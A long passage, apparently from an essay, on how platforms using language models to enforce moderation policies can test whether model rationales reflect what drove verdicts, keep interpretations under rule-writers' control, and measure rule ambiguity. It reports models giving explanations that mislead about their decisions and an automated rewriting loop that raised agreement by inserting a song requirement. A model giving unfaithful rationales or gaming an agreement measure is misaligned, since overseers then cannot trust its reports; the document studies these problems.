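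Changing a definition is a finer test of whether verdicts depend on the policy's wording. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine language models comments from five toxicity datasets, with definitions taken from other datasets. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar trait, made the models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. The wording affected the verdicts, but the models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition. A platform therefore couldn't tell from the confidence scores that it had pasted in the wrong definition of "glorifies".

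The models' earlier understanding of the words also persisted. When a model misjudged a comment before being given a definition, adding definitions or examples corrected the mistake only 34.8% of the time, and only 20.8% when the model had been more than 90% confident. A "mistake" here means a disagreement with the dataset's labels, some of which may be wrong. The models are also now old.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain the concept in its own words. The closer this explanation was to the dataset's definition, the more accurate the model tended to be on that dataset (a partial correlation of 0.41). A platform could ask several models what glorifying violence means before showing them its policy, and prefer one whose answer resembles what the rule-writers intend.

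Reading the rationale is a weaker check than changing the prompt. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on decisions under policies, contracts and regulations. In their example, two rationales give different reasons for correctly rejecting a claim. One cites a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused. The other notes the waiver and cites the contract, which doesn't cover the loss. On average, 40.2% of the models' correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. The true figure may be lower, because a manual review found that automatic labelling had identified only 78.5% of complete rationales.

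Among the correct answers, the best of seventeen existing automated evaluators distinguished complete rationales from incomplete ones with an AUROC of 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5. An evaluator that can't reliably detect a missing waiver in the text is unlikely to detect an influence on the decision that the text never mentions.

### Three tests on the shopkeeper's clip

A platform can test its own system by changing one part of the prompt at a time and checking whether the verdict and rationale change together. Suppose its policy prohibits both glorifying violence and encouraging dangerous acts, and the model removes the shopkeeper's clip under the glorification rule. The invented results below come from 20 runs of each version. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's output varies, so a single run can't establish whether its explanation is faithful.

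| Change to the prompt | Removals in 20 runs | Usual reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | The caption glorifies violence |
| Delete the rule on spam | 18 | The caption glorifies violence |
| Delete the rule on glorifying violence | 16 | The caption encourages dangerous acts |
| Delete both rules on violence and danger | 11 | The caption glorifies violence |
| Define "glorifies" as celebrating cruelty or excessive force | 3 | One blow stopped a burglary |
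| Add that the uploader is a retired police officer | 9 | The caption glorifies violence (when removed) |

Deleting the spam rule is a control. If it had changed many verdicts, the platform would know that the model reacts to any edit, and the other rows would be weak evidence of what produced its decisions.

The 16 removals made without the glorification rule don't prove that the cited reason was false, because another rule may have been enough to support removal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this problem in access controls and benefit rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact bars admission. A model correctly cites the assets, but the family would still be ineligible after reducing them. When several reasons applied, fixing one that was correctly stated almost never reversed the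 denial in six of the seven rule systems. The platform should therefore ask the model for every rule that the clip breaks and delete all those rules together.

With both rules gone, the model still removes the clip in 11 runs and cites a prohibition that the policy no longer contains. That prohibition must come from its training, so the platform can't claim that the written policy produced the original verdict, even though the original rationale quoted the policy accurately.

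The result is more encouraging under the narrow definition. Removals drop to three and the rationale now discusses the amount of force, so the verdict and the stated reason changed together. This model seems to follow the policy where it is explicit and rely on its training where the policy gives no guidance. If the rule-writers want to protect clips like this one, they should include the definition in the policy.

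A larger version of the test would use many clips and two definitions that require opposite outcomes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) trains models on 1,908 such pairs, each with one image, a policy that should block it and another that should allow it. *SingGuard* (2026) also includes policy edits that should not change the verdict, which would catch a model that tends to change its answer after any edit.

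The police officer result is the most worrying. Removals fall from 18 to nine when the uploader is described as a police officer, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a hundred such comparisons. Neither the policy nor any of the rationales mentions the uploader's job. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) presents a general way to check whether the concepts that most affect a model's answers are the ones its explanations mention. To find out whether the model favours police officers in general, the platform would need to add the same detail to several hundred clips, and then try other jobs, names and nationalities.

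Asking the model what would have changed its verdict is easier but less reliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models could propose changes that reversed their answers, but these were usually so large that they revealed little. When models tried to make the smallest change that would work, it often didn't reverse the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models did better, but that prompting them to reason from a rationale made their proposals more like human ones and less likely to change the verdict.

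### Whether the cause matters

One view is that a decision stands if someone can derive it from the rules, whatever caused it. O'Herlihy and Català (2026) use this standard in their Reddit audit, *Escaping the Agreement Trap*. They accept that a chain of thought may be a rationalisation, but this doesn't undermine their test, because the validity of a derivation doesn't depend on who wrote it or when.

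This view works well for easy cases. If a user posts a video of a massacre set to triumphant music, the rule requires removal, and the user gains little from learning that the model reacted mainly to the soundtrack. The platform would still want to know, because the model might miss a similar video without music.

The opposing view is that reasons written afterwards can't predict the next case or reveal bias. The claim about prediction is too strong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation for the first. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

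gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.30, because accuracy rose by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30. Gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the 18 models. Explanations from another model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

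But 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, whereas a user who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

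Across the whole study, hidden social bias wasn't the main cause of misleading explanations. In the income prediction task, for example, changes in education were associated with more misleading explanations, while changes in race or sex made almost no difference. None of the tasks involved moderation, so a platform can't assume the same is true of its own rationales.

Bias is the stronger objection to relying on derivability, especially in cases the policy leaves open. Suppose a platform receives 500 vigilante clips from each of two neighbourhoods, and its policy says nothing about self-defence. The model removes 400 from the first and 200 from the second. Since the policy supports either outcome for every clip, all 1,000 decisions are defensible and the Defensibility Index is 100%. The valid rationale for each removal can't explain why people in the first neighbourhood lost twice as many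 posts. In such cases, the platform needs evidence of what caused the decisions as well as a valid derivation.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency can't defend a decision in court on grounds it didn't give when it made the decision. The Court applied the same rule in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), which concerned a banker whom a regulator had barred from the industry. An agency may still reconsider a decision and reach the same result for better reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission did this after the 1943 ruling, and the Court upheld its new decision in 1947.

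A rationale can satisfy the Chenery principle without having caused the decision, because the principle only compares the reasons an agency gave at the time with the ones it offers later. It also binds government agencies, not private platforms. A platform could still usefully apply it by storing the rule, its reading of the rule and its rationale with each verdict, and defending the verdict on that basis if the user appeals. If a reviewer later finds a better reason, the platform could record a new decision under the reviewer's name. Otherwise, if a language model wrote new reasons on appeal, the platform could adopt a new reading of "glorifies" without anyone having chosen it.

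### How rationales affect reviewers

Human review is a weaker safeguard if the model's rationale persuades the reviewer. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) surveyed 2,400 people about explanations of hateful and harmless posts. They rated the explanations highly for fluency, persuasiveness and logic, but the researchers warn that persuasive explanations could lead readers to misjudge the posts. Newer models write more fluently than GPT-3, so the risk may have grown.

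Rationales can also help. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) found that structured explanations made moderators faster in a study of 25 professionals who worked for Snapchat. Faster reviews are useful only if reviewers still catch the model's mistakes. The study also assumed that each post had a single correct label, so it can't show what happens when a reviewer reads a confidently worded argument about a post that the rule doesn't clearly allow or prohibit.

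In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations made people more accurate at predicting a model's answers and more confident in their predictions. But a reviewer who reads one of the highly misleading explanations that Mayne and colleagues describe might become more confident in a wrong prediction.

A platform could measure how much fluent arguments sway its own reviewers. It could choose 400 posts whose correct outcome is clear, attach a fluent argument for the wrong outcome to a random half, and compare reviewers' error rates on the two halves. For undecided posts such as the shopkeeper's clip, it could show some reviewers the model's argument for removal, others an equally fluent argument for keeping the post, and a third group no argument. If the removal rates differ widely, the model's rationale is influencing which reading of the rule the reviewers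 apply.

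## What accountability to the rule-writers requires

If a model's argument can lead reviewers to adopt its reading of "glorifies", the platform may end up enforcing a policy that its policy team never chose. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Citron, describes a similar problem in American government. Agencies had programmers turn rules on welfare, medical benefits and air travel into software. The programmers had to interpret the rules to write the code, and their interpretations then applied to everyone. Citron argues that the programmers were making policy without the authority or expertise to do so.

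Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. The state took two years to correct it. Caseworkers reviewed the system's recommendations before issuing decisions, but the system still produced hundreds of thousands of errors. Citron attributes this kind of failure to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it.

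The cancer rule contradicted the law, so anyone who compared the two could find the mistake. A less clear case was the system's question asking food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, which Citron thinks arguably created a new rule. A hidden reading of "glorifies" is more like the beggar question, because comparing it with the written policy wouldn't show that it was an error.

Her argument applies only partly to platforms. Agencies get their power from elected legislatures, whereas a policy team gets its power from the company, which could give the job to its engineers instead. But a company that makes a policy team responsible for its rules can't fairly blame that team for an interpretation the team never saw.

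### How a reading changes unnoticed

Moderation software seldom contains a line of code that defines "glorifies". Palla and colleagues list annotation guidelines, training data, thresholds and annotator training among the ways a platform turns a policy into decisions. When a platform uses language models, the machine-learning staff who write the prompts also shape the policy's meaning, and they may have no training in policy work. The examples below are invented.

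| Change | Who might make it | Possible effect on clips like the shopkeeper's |
|---|---|---|
| A new example in the annotators' guidance | Operations staff | Annotators start labelling praise for self-defence as a violation |
| A reworded prompt | Engineers | The model gives less weight to the burglary |
| A model update | The vendor | The same prompt produces different verdicts |
| A lower threshold | Engineers | Clips that used to go to reviewers come down automatically |

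None of these changes alters the public rule. If a bad decision follows, policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's provider may all have contributed to it, which Palla and colleagues warn makes responsibility hard to assign. Outsiders have even less information because, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues, systems with published harm categories often use private severity data to set thresholds.

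Exceptions are easy to lose when a written rule is turned into code or a prompt. A US federal rule limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, but it has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions. Citron worries that programmers will be tempted to code only the three-month limit. An engineer who pastes a ban on glorifying violence into a prompt, but leaves out the paragraph exempting news reporting, changes the policy in the same way.

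Citron's remedies and later work on accountable software suggest five requirements for keeping these choices under the rule-writers' control:

1. The platform writes down its reading of each vague term where the rule-writers can see it.
2. Staff can trace every decision to a policy version, prompt, model and threshold.
3. Undecided cases go to someone with authority over the policy.
4. The rule-writers can correct a reading and see which decisions change.
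5. Engineers report a model or prompt change that shifts a reading before they release it.

### Writing the reading down

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argue that software often measures things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its designers have to infer these from things they can observe, and mismatches between the two may harm people. Glorification can't be observed directly either, so a platform infers it from the video, the caption and some annotators' labels.

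Jacobs and Wallach borrow two tests from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A classifier that scores the shopkeeper's clip 0.97 every time is reliable, but nobody can tell whether it is valid until someone defines "glorifies". Once the rule-writers do, engineers can check whether the score covers everything in the definition, and whether it also rises for things outside it, such as any video of a fight. Jacobs and Wallach add that people dispute the meaning of some concepts, including fairness, so designers should say which meaning they use.

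A platform could keep a register with an entry for each reading, giving the wording, who adopted the reading, the date, the reasons, and a few examples of posts that break the rule under that reading and posts that don't. It would copy the definitions in annotators' guidance and prompts from the register, and the policy team would have to approve any definition that isn't in it. For a small forum, one shared page would be enough.

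The register needs an entry only where two plausible readings lead to different outcomes. It can't cover every possible interpretation, and Citron accepts that agencies couldn't write a rule for each one either.

When rule-writers write readings for software, they may choose whichever reading the software handles best. Citron cites an account of technology specialists in Massachusetts who talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Palla and colleagues fear that language models will similarly push platforms towards simple, uniform rules. Under the broad reading of "glorifies", a model only has to detect praise for a violent act, while the narrow reading also requires it to judge how much force the shopkeeper needed. A team might choose the broad reading just because it is easier to automate, so the register should record the reason for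 the choice.

### Tracing a decision

Citron recommends audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each small decision a system makes, and who entered those facts. Colorado's system kept no such record. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a history of every change to a prompt and the reason for it, similar to the version histories programmers keep.

They also point out that documenting every small edit takes a lot of work, but if staff document too few, nobody can follow how enforcement has changed. Staff can't reliably judge an edit's importance by looking at it, since even new punctuation can change some verdicts. Software could save every version automatically and ask for a written reason only when an edit changes verdicts on a fixed set of test posts.

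An entry for the shopkeeper's clip might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Post | Clip of a shopkeeper knocking down a burglar, captioned "Legend. More of this please" |
| Rule | Violence policy, version 12: "Remove content that glorifies violence" |
| Relevant facts | One blow during a burglary; the caption praises the shopkeeper and asks for more |
| Reading of "glorifies" | None adopted for self-defence |
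| Classifier | Version 31, trained on labels made under guidance version 8; score 0.97 |
| Removal threshold | 0.75, approved by the policy team on 3 February |
| Language model and prompt | Model version 6, prompt version 44; "remove" in seven of ten runs |
| Audit of both outcomes | Removal defensible; leaving up defensible |
| Action on 2 June | Escalation to the policy team; clip stays up but out of recommendations |
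| Decision on 9 June | Policy team adopts the narrow reading; clip stays up and returns to recommendations |

The fourth line matters most because the clip's score is well above the threshold, so the system would have removed it if a missing reading didn't block automatic action. Anyone who wonders why the score was so high can also use the entry to find version 8 of the guidance, which doesn't mention self-defence. The log doesn't show what happened inside the model, so the platform would still have to vary the prompt to test whether the stated reasons affected the verdict.

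A log is useful only if it is accurate. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountable Algorithms* that even when an organisation publishes its rule, people can wonder whether it used that rule in their case. Their goal is "procedural regularity", which means making decisions under announced rules and applying those rules consistently.

One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment. Before making any decisions, the organisation publishes a short code computed from its policy and software. The code reveals neither, but it will no longer match if someone changes either one later. The organisation can then prove that the version it committed to produced a particular result, without disclosing that version to the public.

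Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The lottery's software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. They propose generating the draw from a recorded starting number, or seed. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a platform should likewise save the seed, the settings and the full output of each run.

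Their method is limited for classifiers that learn their rules from examples, because the designers never write the rule down and so can't verify it directly. Policymakers instead have to specify properties that the system should have. For example, a policy team could require that a burglar's nationality never affects the verdict.

### Giving undecided cases to someone with authority

Citron would automate less than most platforms do. She argues that agencies shouldn't automate decisions that call for a standard, because software fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance and leaves no room for discretion. She treats indeterminate terms as a sign of such decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out using software to apply the word "glorifies" at all.

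This is too strict for easy cases such as the massacre video, but it is a good argument against automatically removing the shopkeeper's clip.

Frontline reviewers have little discretion, so sending the clip to one wouldn't solve the problem. They often have instructions for when to escalate a post, but according to Chakrabarti and colleagues, the specialists who receive those posts can examine only a tiny fraction of all decisions.

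The platform should therefore escalate questions instead of individual posts. A large platform might have more than a million undecided posts a quarter. If they raised only 2,000 different questions, the specialists would answer about 150 a week, which a large team could manage. Software could group similar posts for which an audit finds both outcomes defensible. The policy team would receive one question per group, such as "Does praise for force that stops a crime glorify violence?", with ten varied clips and an estimate of how many posts the answer affects.

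The team should answer before it sees the model's decision. In Citron's view, courts owe no deference to policies that programmers create in code, though in practice automation bias leads people to defer to them heavily. How a classifier applies "glorifies" deserves no deference either, however many clips it has already removed.

The rule-writers also have to decide what happens to a post while they consider the question. Meta removes some symbols by default when a user's intent is unclear. A team that thinks wrongful removal is the worse mistake would leave the post up, perhaps with limited distribution.

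### Correcting a reading

If the policy team adopts the narrow reading, an engineer can add it to a prompt that day, but relabelling examples and retraining a classifier may take much longer.

People work around software they can't correct. While Colorado's caseworkers waited for programmers to fix the benefits system, they entered fictitious data to get the right results, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Moderators could similarly label permitted vigilante clips as news reports to stop the software from removing them. Those false labels might enter the training data for the next classifier. To avoid this, the platform should stop automatically removing the affected clips as soon as the rule-writers correct the reading of the policy.

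Before the correction takes effect, the rule-writers should see how it would change past decisions. Suppose engineers rerun the model on 10,000 old removals with the new definition, and it would restore 420 of the posts. In 380 of them, someone stops a crime with no more force than necessary, which the rule-writers meant to allow. The other 40 show security guards beating shoplifters who have already given up. The rule-writers can then add that the exemption ends when the threat ends, and run the test again.

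The test should also include posts the platform left up. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who check the decisions made about them can't be relied on to catch departures from the rules when those departures favour them. A user whose tribute to a gunman stays online has no reason to appeal, so the rule-writers will learn of the mistake only if a viewer reports it or someone examines decisions nobody contested.

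### Reporting changes before release

Colorado tried out its benefits system in a few counties for only 20 days before launching it across the state, and the vendor hadn't tested it for mistakes in the policy. Citron recommends that independent policy experts write hypothetical cases with expected outcomes, and that agencies test their systems on them before launch, during implementation and whenever a policy changes. Palla and colleagues suggest collecting difficult real cases, such as satire and regional references. A platform also needs to rerun its tests when it changes a model or prompt, because either change can alter how the system interprets the policy, even if the policy itself hasn't changed.

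Overall accuracy can conceal such a shift. In this invented example, the rule-writers have decided 400 test posts themselves.

| Test posts | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40 clips of people stopping a crime | 38 | 28 |
| 360 other posts | 322 | 332 |
| All 400 posts | 360 | 360 |

The new model makes ten more mistakes than the old one on clips like the shopkeeper's, probably because it applies "glorifies" more broadly. An engineer who looked only at total accuracy would miss this, because both models are 90% accurate. The engineer should first run the old model again to see how much its verdicts vary by chance. If the difference is larger than that variation, the policy team should see the ten clips and decide whether to accept the new model, keep the old one or ask for a better prompt.

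A test suite becomes less useful if engineers or vendors build their systems to pass it. Citron recommends continually adding new cases and suggests that agencies consider keeping the details confidential. Even a confidential suite contains only the kinds of posts someone thought to include, so the rule-writers should also review a sample of live decisions after each release.

Platforms will face pressure to skip these checks. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before an election, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used uncertified updates to get new features or bug fixes. A platform hit by a sudden wave of abuse may have good reason to change a prompt immediately. It could allow emergency changes that expire after a few days unless the policy team approves them.

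### Rule-writers who never agreed

The policy team may never have shared an intention about vigilante clips, because vague wording lets colleagues who disagree adopt the same rule. Legal scholars have the same doubt about legislatures, whose members can vote for the same text for opposite reasons. If accountability required recovering the rule-writers' original shared intention, it would often be impossible.

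The five requirements call for a choice by the people who now have authority, so they don't depend on an original intention. A divided team can choose by majority vote or leave the choice to its head. The team should then log the choice as a decision made on 9 June, without claiming that version 12 of the policy had always meant this.

A team may also prefer not to choose a reading, because critics could quote a written one and one side of the team would see that it had lost. This objection is harder to answer, since no logging system can force the team to decide. But the software will keep making decisions about vigilante clips whether or not the team has adopted a reading. If the log shows that the platform removed 5,000 of them with "none adopted" beside the rule, the team's managers can ask why.

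Rule-writers can also agree on a purpose but write a rule that works against it. For example, a ban on pictures of corpses may also cover an investigator's evidence of a war crime. If the model makes an exception, it is guessing at the purpose, and a model free to do that could rewrite any rule. If it applies the words strictly, it may do something that none of the rule-writers wanted. A reasonable compromise is for the model to follow the text, flag apparent conflicts with the rule's purpose and apply a mild temporary measure, such as a warning screen. This would require the rule-writers to state the purpose alongside the rule, and the model would still miss some conflicts.

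### Models that a vendor controls

Many platforms rent their models from another company, which can change them or withdraw them, as Google is doing with Perspective API. The company may also refuse to say how a model works. When someone asked for the code of Texas's benefits system, the state agency argued that it wasn't public information, and the Texas attorney general agreed.

A platform can protect itself partly by contract. Citron suggests that procurement rules could require a system to pass tests before a state accepts it. A platform could also insist on a fixed model version and several months' notice before the vendor retires it. The vendor could use the cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues describe to prove that it ran the tested model without revealing the model, though for a large language model the proof would probably take far more computation than the moderation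 decision.

Volunteer moderators have little power to negotiate such terms, so an open model may suit them better. Anyone can download CoPE, the model that Chakrabarti and colleagues trained to follow written policies, and run it on a single consumer graphics card. The moderators would then decide when to update it. They still wouldn't know what CoPE had learned about "glorifies" before they wrote their policy, so they would need to test the model on their own cases.

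### Faithful enforcement of a bad reading

A platform could meet all five requirements and still treat its users unjustly. For example, its policy team might interpret "glorifies" so that praise for police violence stays up and praise for resisting the police comes down. The team could document, test and enforce this interpretation without error. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy. Closer control could even do harm, because moderators who consider an interpretation unjust would find it harder to quietly apply it less strictly.

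Quiet disobedience is a poor safeguard, though, because users can't rely on it and the same freedom allows moderators to be harsher with people they dislike. A written interpretation of the policy, with a name and date, would give critics something definite to challenge and someone to hold responsible. But critics would need access to it, and a platform could meet all five requirements with a register that only its own staff can read.

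## Finding and rewriting unclear rules

Rule-writers can settle a question only if they know it exists. In the running example, the policy team learned from an escalated clip that its rule didn't cover self-defence. A team can also look for such gaps in advance by having several interpreters apply a rule to the same posts and seeing where they disagree. The interpreters can be moderators, different language models, or one model told to use several methods of interpretation.

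### Measuring disagreement

Suppose ten interpreters judge the shopkeeper's clip, and a share p of them would remove it. The entropy of their verdicts, in bits, uses the same formula that Yadav applied to a model's probabilities:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If six interpreters would remove the clip and four would leave it up, the entropy H is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or 0.97. A nine-to-one split gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47. Entropy is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it divides evenly. The average over many posts gives a score for the rule, and the team can examine the posts with the highest entropy to see where the rule is unclear.

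The score depends heavily on which posts the panel sees, since nobody disagrees about posts unrelated to the rule, such as recipes. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) have a language model read two competing policies and write cases that comply with one and violate the other. A platform could generate test posts this way from the broad and narrow readings of "glorifies".

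Raters then say whether the policy permits each case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A clear "permitted" counts as x = 1, a clear "prohibited" as 0, and contradictory or doubtful answers as 0.5. The disagreement score is:

4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

Here x̄ is the average of x across the raters. If all ten raters are unsure about the shopkeeper's clip, the score is 1 and comes entirely from the first term. If five are sure the policy permits it and five are sure it doesn't, the score is also 1 but comes entirely from the second term. Unsure raters may need more facts about the clip, or a rule that mentions its subject. When confident raters are divided, the rule-writers have to choose between their readings.

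Asking a language model how ambiguous a policy sounds is a poor substitute for measuring how much raters disagree about it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested policies that sounded decisive but divided raters, and others that sounded vague but on which raters agreed. A model that rated ambiguity directly could not distinguish the two kinds, but a panel of simulated raters could. The evidence is preliminary, because the comparison with human raters covered only university rules on speech.

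High disagreement is a good reason to reread a rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule needs changing. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave five OpenAI models requests that forced a choice between two values. Three judge models then checked the responses against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. All five models failed the check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of requests to which they had responded very differently. When very different responses all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable option. But most of the disagreements didn't fit this pattern, and the judges agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42).

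### An experiment with rules for chatbots

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses panel entropy both to find unclear rules and to rewrite them. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Judge models then decided whether responses in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied with each rule. Because these rules cover how an AI system should behave, the results may not carry over to a platform's rules for its users.

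The first panel consisted of five open models, which judged a sample of 1,000 exchanges. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the exchanges. The most divisive rule, which required responses to recognise a right to equality and protection from discrimination, split the panel on 94% of exchanges, with an average entropy of 0.81. Five models can split only four to one (an entropy of 0.72) or three to two (0.97), so these figures imply that about half of all exchanges produced a three-to-two split.

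Much of this disagreement was probably about whether the rule applied at all. If a user asks how to fix a bicycle, the answer won't mention equality, and the rule leaves unclear whether that is a violation. A ban on glorifying violence has less of this problem, because a post about bicycles plainly complies.

The researchers then wrote 12 instructions telling the panel how to interpret the rules. They based these on canons, the principles that courts use to interpret statutes. One instruction is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and another is to serve that purpose. A third, "negative implication", is to treat any list in a rule as complete. The table shows the average entropy on 5,000 exchanges for the five rules that had divided the panel most.

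| Rule for the chatbot's response | No instruction | Best instruction | Worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best instruction reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, but which instruction was best varied by rule. The prompts that imposed a method also warned the models that many rules contain ambiguities, and the baseline prompt didn't, so the warning may account for part of the reduction.

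Restricting interpreters to fewer methods can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that in principle it can't. If a platform cuts a panel split nine to one down to the dissenter and one member of the majority, entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.

Without an instruction, all five models tended to read rules broadly overall, though most read some rules against harmful or offensive content narrowly. A platform therefore can't safely guess how a model will read "glorifies". Telling the model to follow the word's ordinary meaning wouldn't settle the shopkeeper's clip either, because that meaning doesn't determine whether the word applies to the clip.

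### Rewriting rules automatically

In their second experiment, the researchers kept the judge fixed and changed the rules. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied all 12 methods in turn and so served as 12 interpreters. A smaller model rewrote five rules that had divided them, using this loop:

1. The smaller model reads a rule and three exchanges that divided the interpreters.
2. It writes ten possible revisions.
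3. The judge applies each revision to a set of difficult exchanges under all 12 methods.
4. The software keeps the revision with the lowest average entropy and repeats the process, for up to ten rounds, until the improvement falls below 0.01.

The researchers also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that discouraged large edits:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

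Edit distance measures how much of the text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The revisions the researchers selected as best had these results on 5,000 exchanges kept out of the rewriting process.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
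| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An entropy of 0.027 is very low. It would result if one of the 12 interpreters dissented on about one exchange in 15 and all 12 agreed on the rest.

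The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. This settles whether a response about bicycles complies, but it does so by making the rule less demanding. Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions thought they kept the original meaning, although a response that ignores torture meets the new rule but arguably not the old one.

The last two revisions are harder to explain, since "prioritise actions that reduce" seems no clearer than "minimise". The same model judged the revisions during rewriting and in the final test, so the process may have found phrases that this model happens to treat consistently. Testing the revisions with the first experiment's panel would have helped check this.

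The loop without reinforcement learning rewrote the rule on long-term risks to require an original song or rhyme promoting safety in every response. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. The loop had instructions to preserve the rule's intent, but it selected revisions only for agreement, and most reviewers thought just one of its five final rewrites preserved the original meaning. A rule that said "Remove every post" would also have an entropy of zero. As He and colleagues acknowledge, greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its writers' intent.

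### Adding detail to Reddit's rules

An experiment on r/AskReddit, a large forum where users ask each other questions, tested the effect of detail written by human moderators. The forum's moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade and publish them in three versions: headings, short descriptions with examples, and a full text with exceptions and worked cases. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions under each version and measured ambiguity with the Ambiguity Index, which is based on the inverse check.

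| Rules given to the audit model | Measured ambiguity | Measured ambiguity, removals only | Defensible decisions | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 18.2% | 32.0% | 97.4% | 962 |
| Short descriptions | 8.8% | 10.2% | 98.0% | 757 |
| Full text | 7.4% | 10.2% | 98.1% | 722 |

Ambiguity fell by 10.8 percentage points, and the short descriptions account for 9.4 of those points. For removals, the full text did not reduce ambiguity further. Removals benefited most because, unlike approvals, they need a rule that authorises them. The share of removals that the rules clearly required rose from 48.5% to 74.6%.

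Defensibility hardly changed, and the number of indefensible decisions fell. This is a little surprising, because extra detail can count against a decision as well as for it, so the full text could have exposed more wrong decisions. The decisions may already have followed the detailed rules, or a longer text may give the audit model more passages to support whatever decision it is given. Auditing the opposite decisions under all three versions would help separate these explanations. The result comes from one forum with unusually mature rules, so other communities may need more than short descriptions.

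### Drafting policies for language models

*Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, 2023) proposes a way to check a policy against the rule-writers' own answers, which neither panel entropy nor the Reddit audit does. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this could shorten policy development from months to hours.

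The experts' labels would have exposed the song requirement immediately. But if experts keep editing the policy until a model matches their labels on a small set of examples, the policy may fit only those examples. The model's stated reasons may also not reflect how it reached its decision, in which case the experts could clarify a sentence that had little to do with the mistake. According to The Decoder, well-trained moderators did better than GPT-4 in every area OpenAI tested, while less well-trained ones did about as well as it did.

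*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) recommends that policies written for language models define each important term once and use it consistently. Willner and Chakrabarti found that without a list of protected groups, a model may overlook gender or extend protection to hobbyists. They also suggest splitting broad categories into smaller ones and listing what each category excludes before what it includes. They put the most common and most important categories first because models tend to choose the first category that fits.

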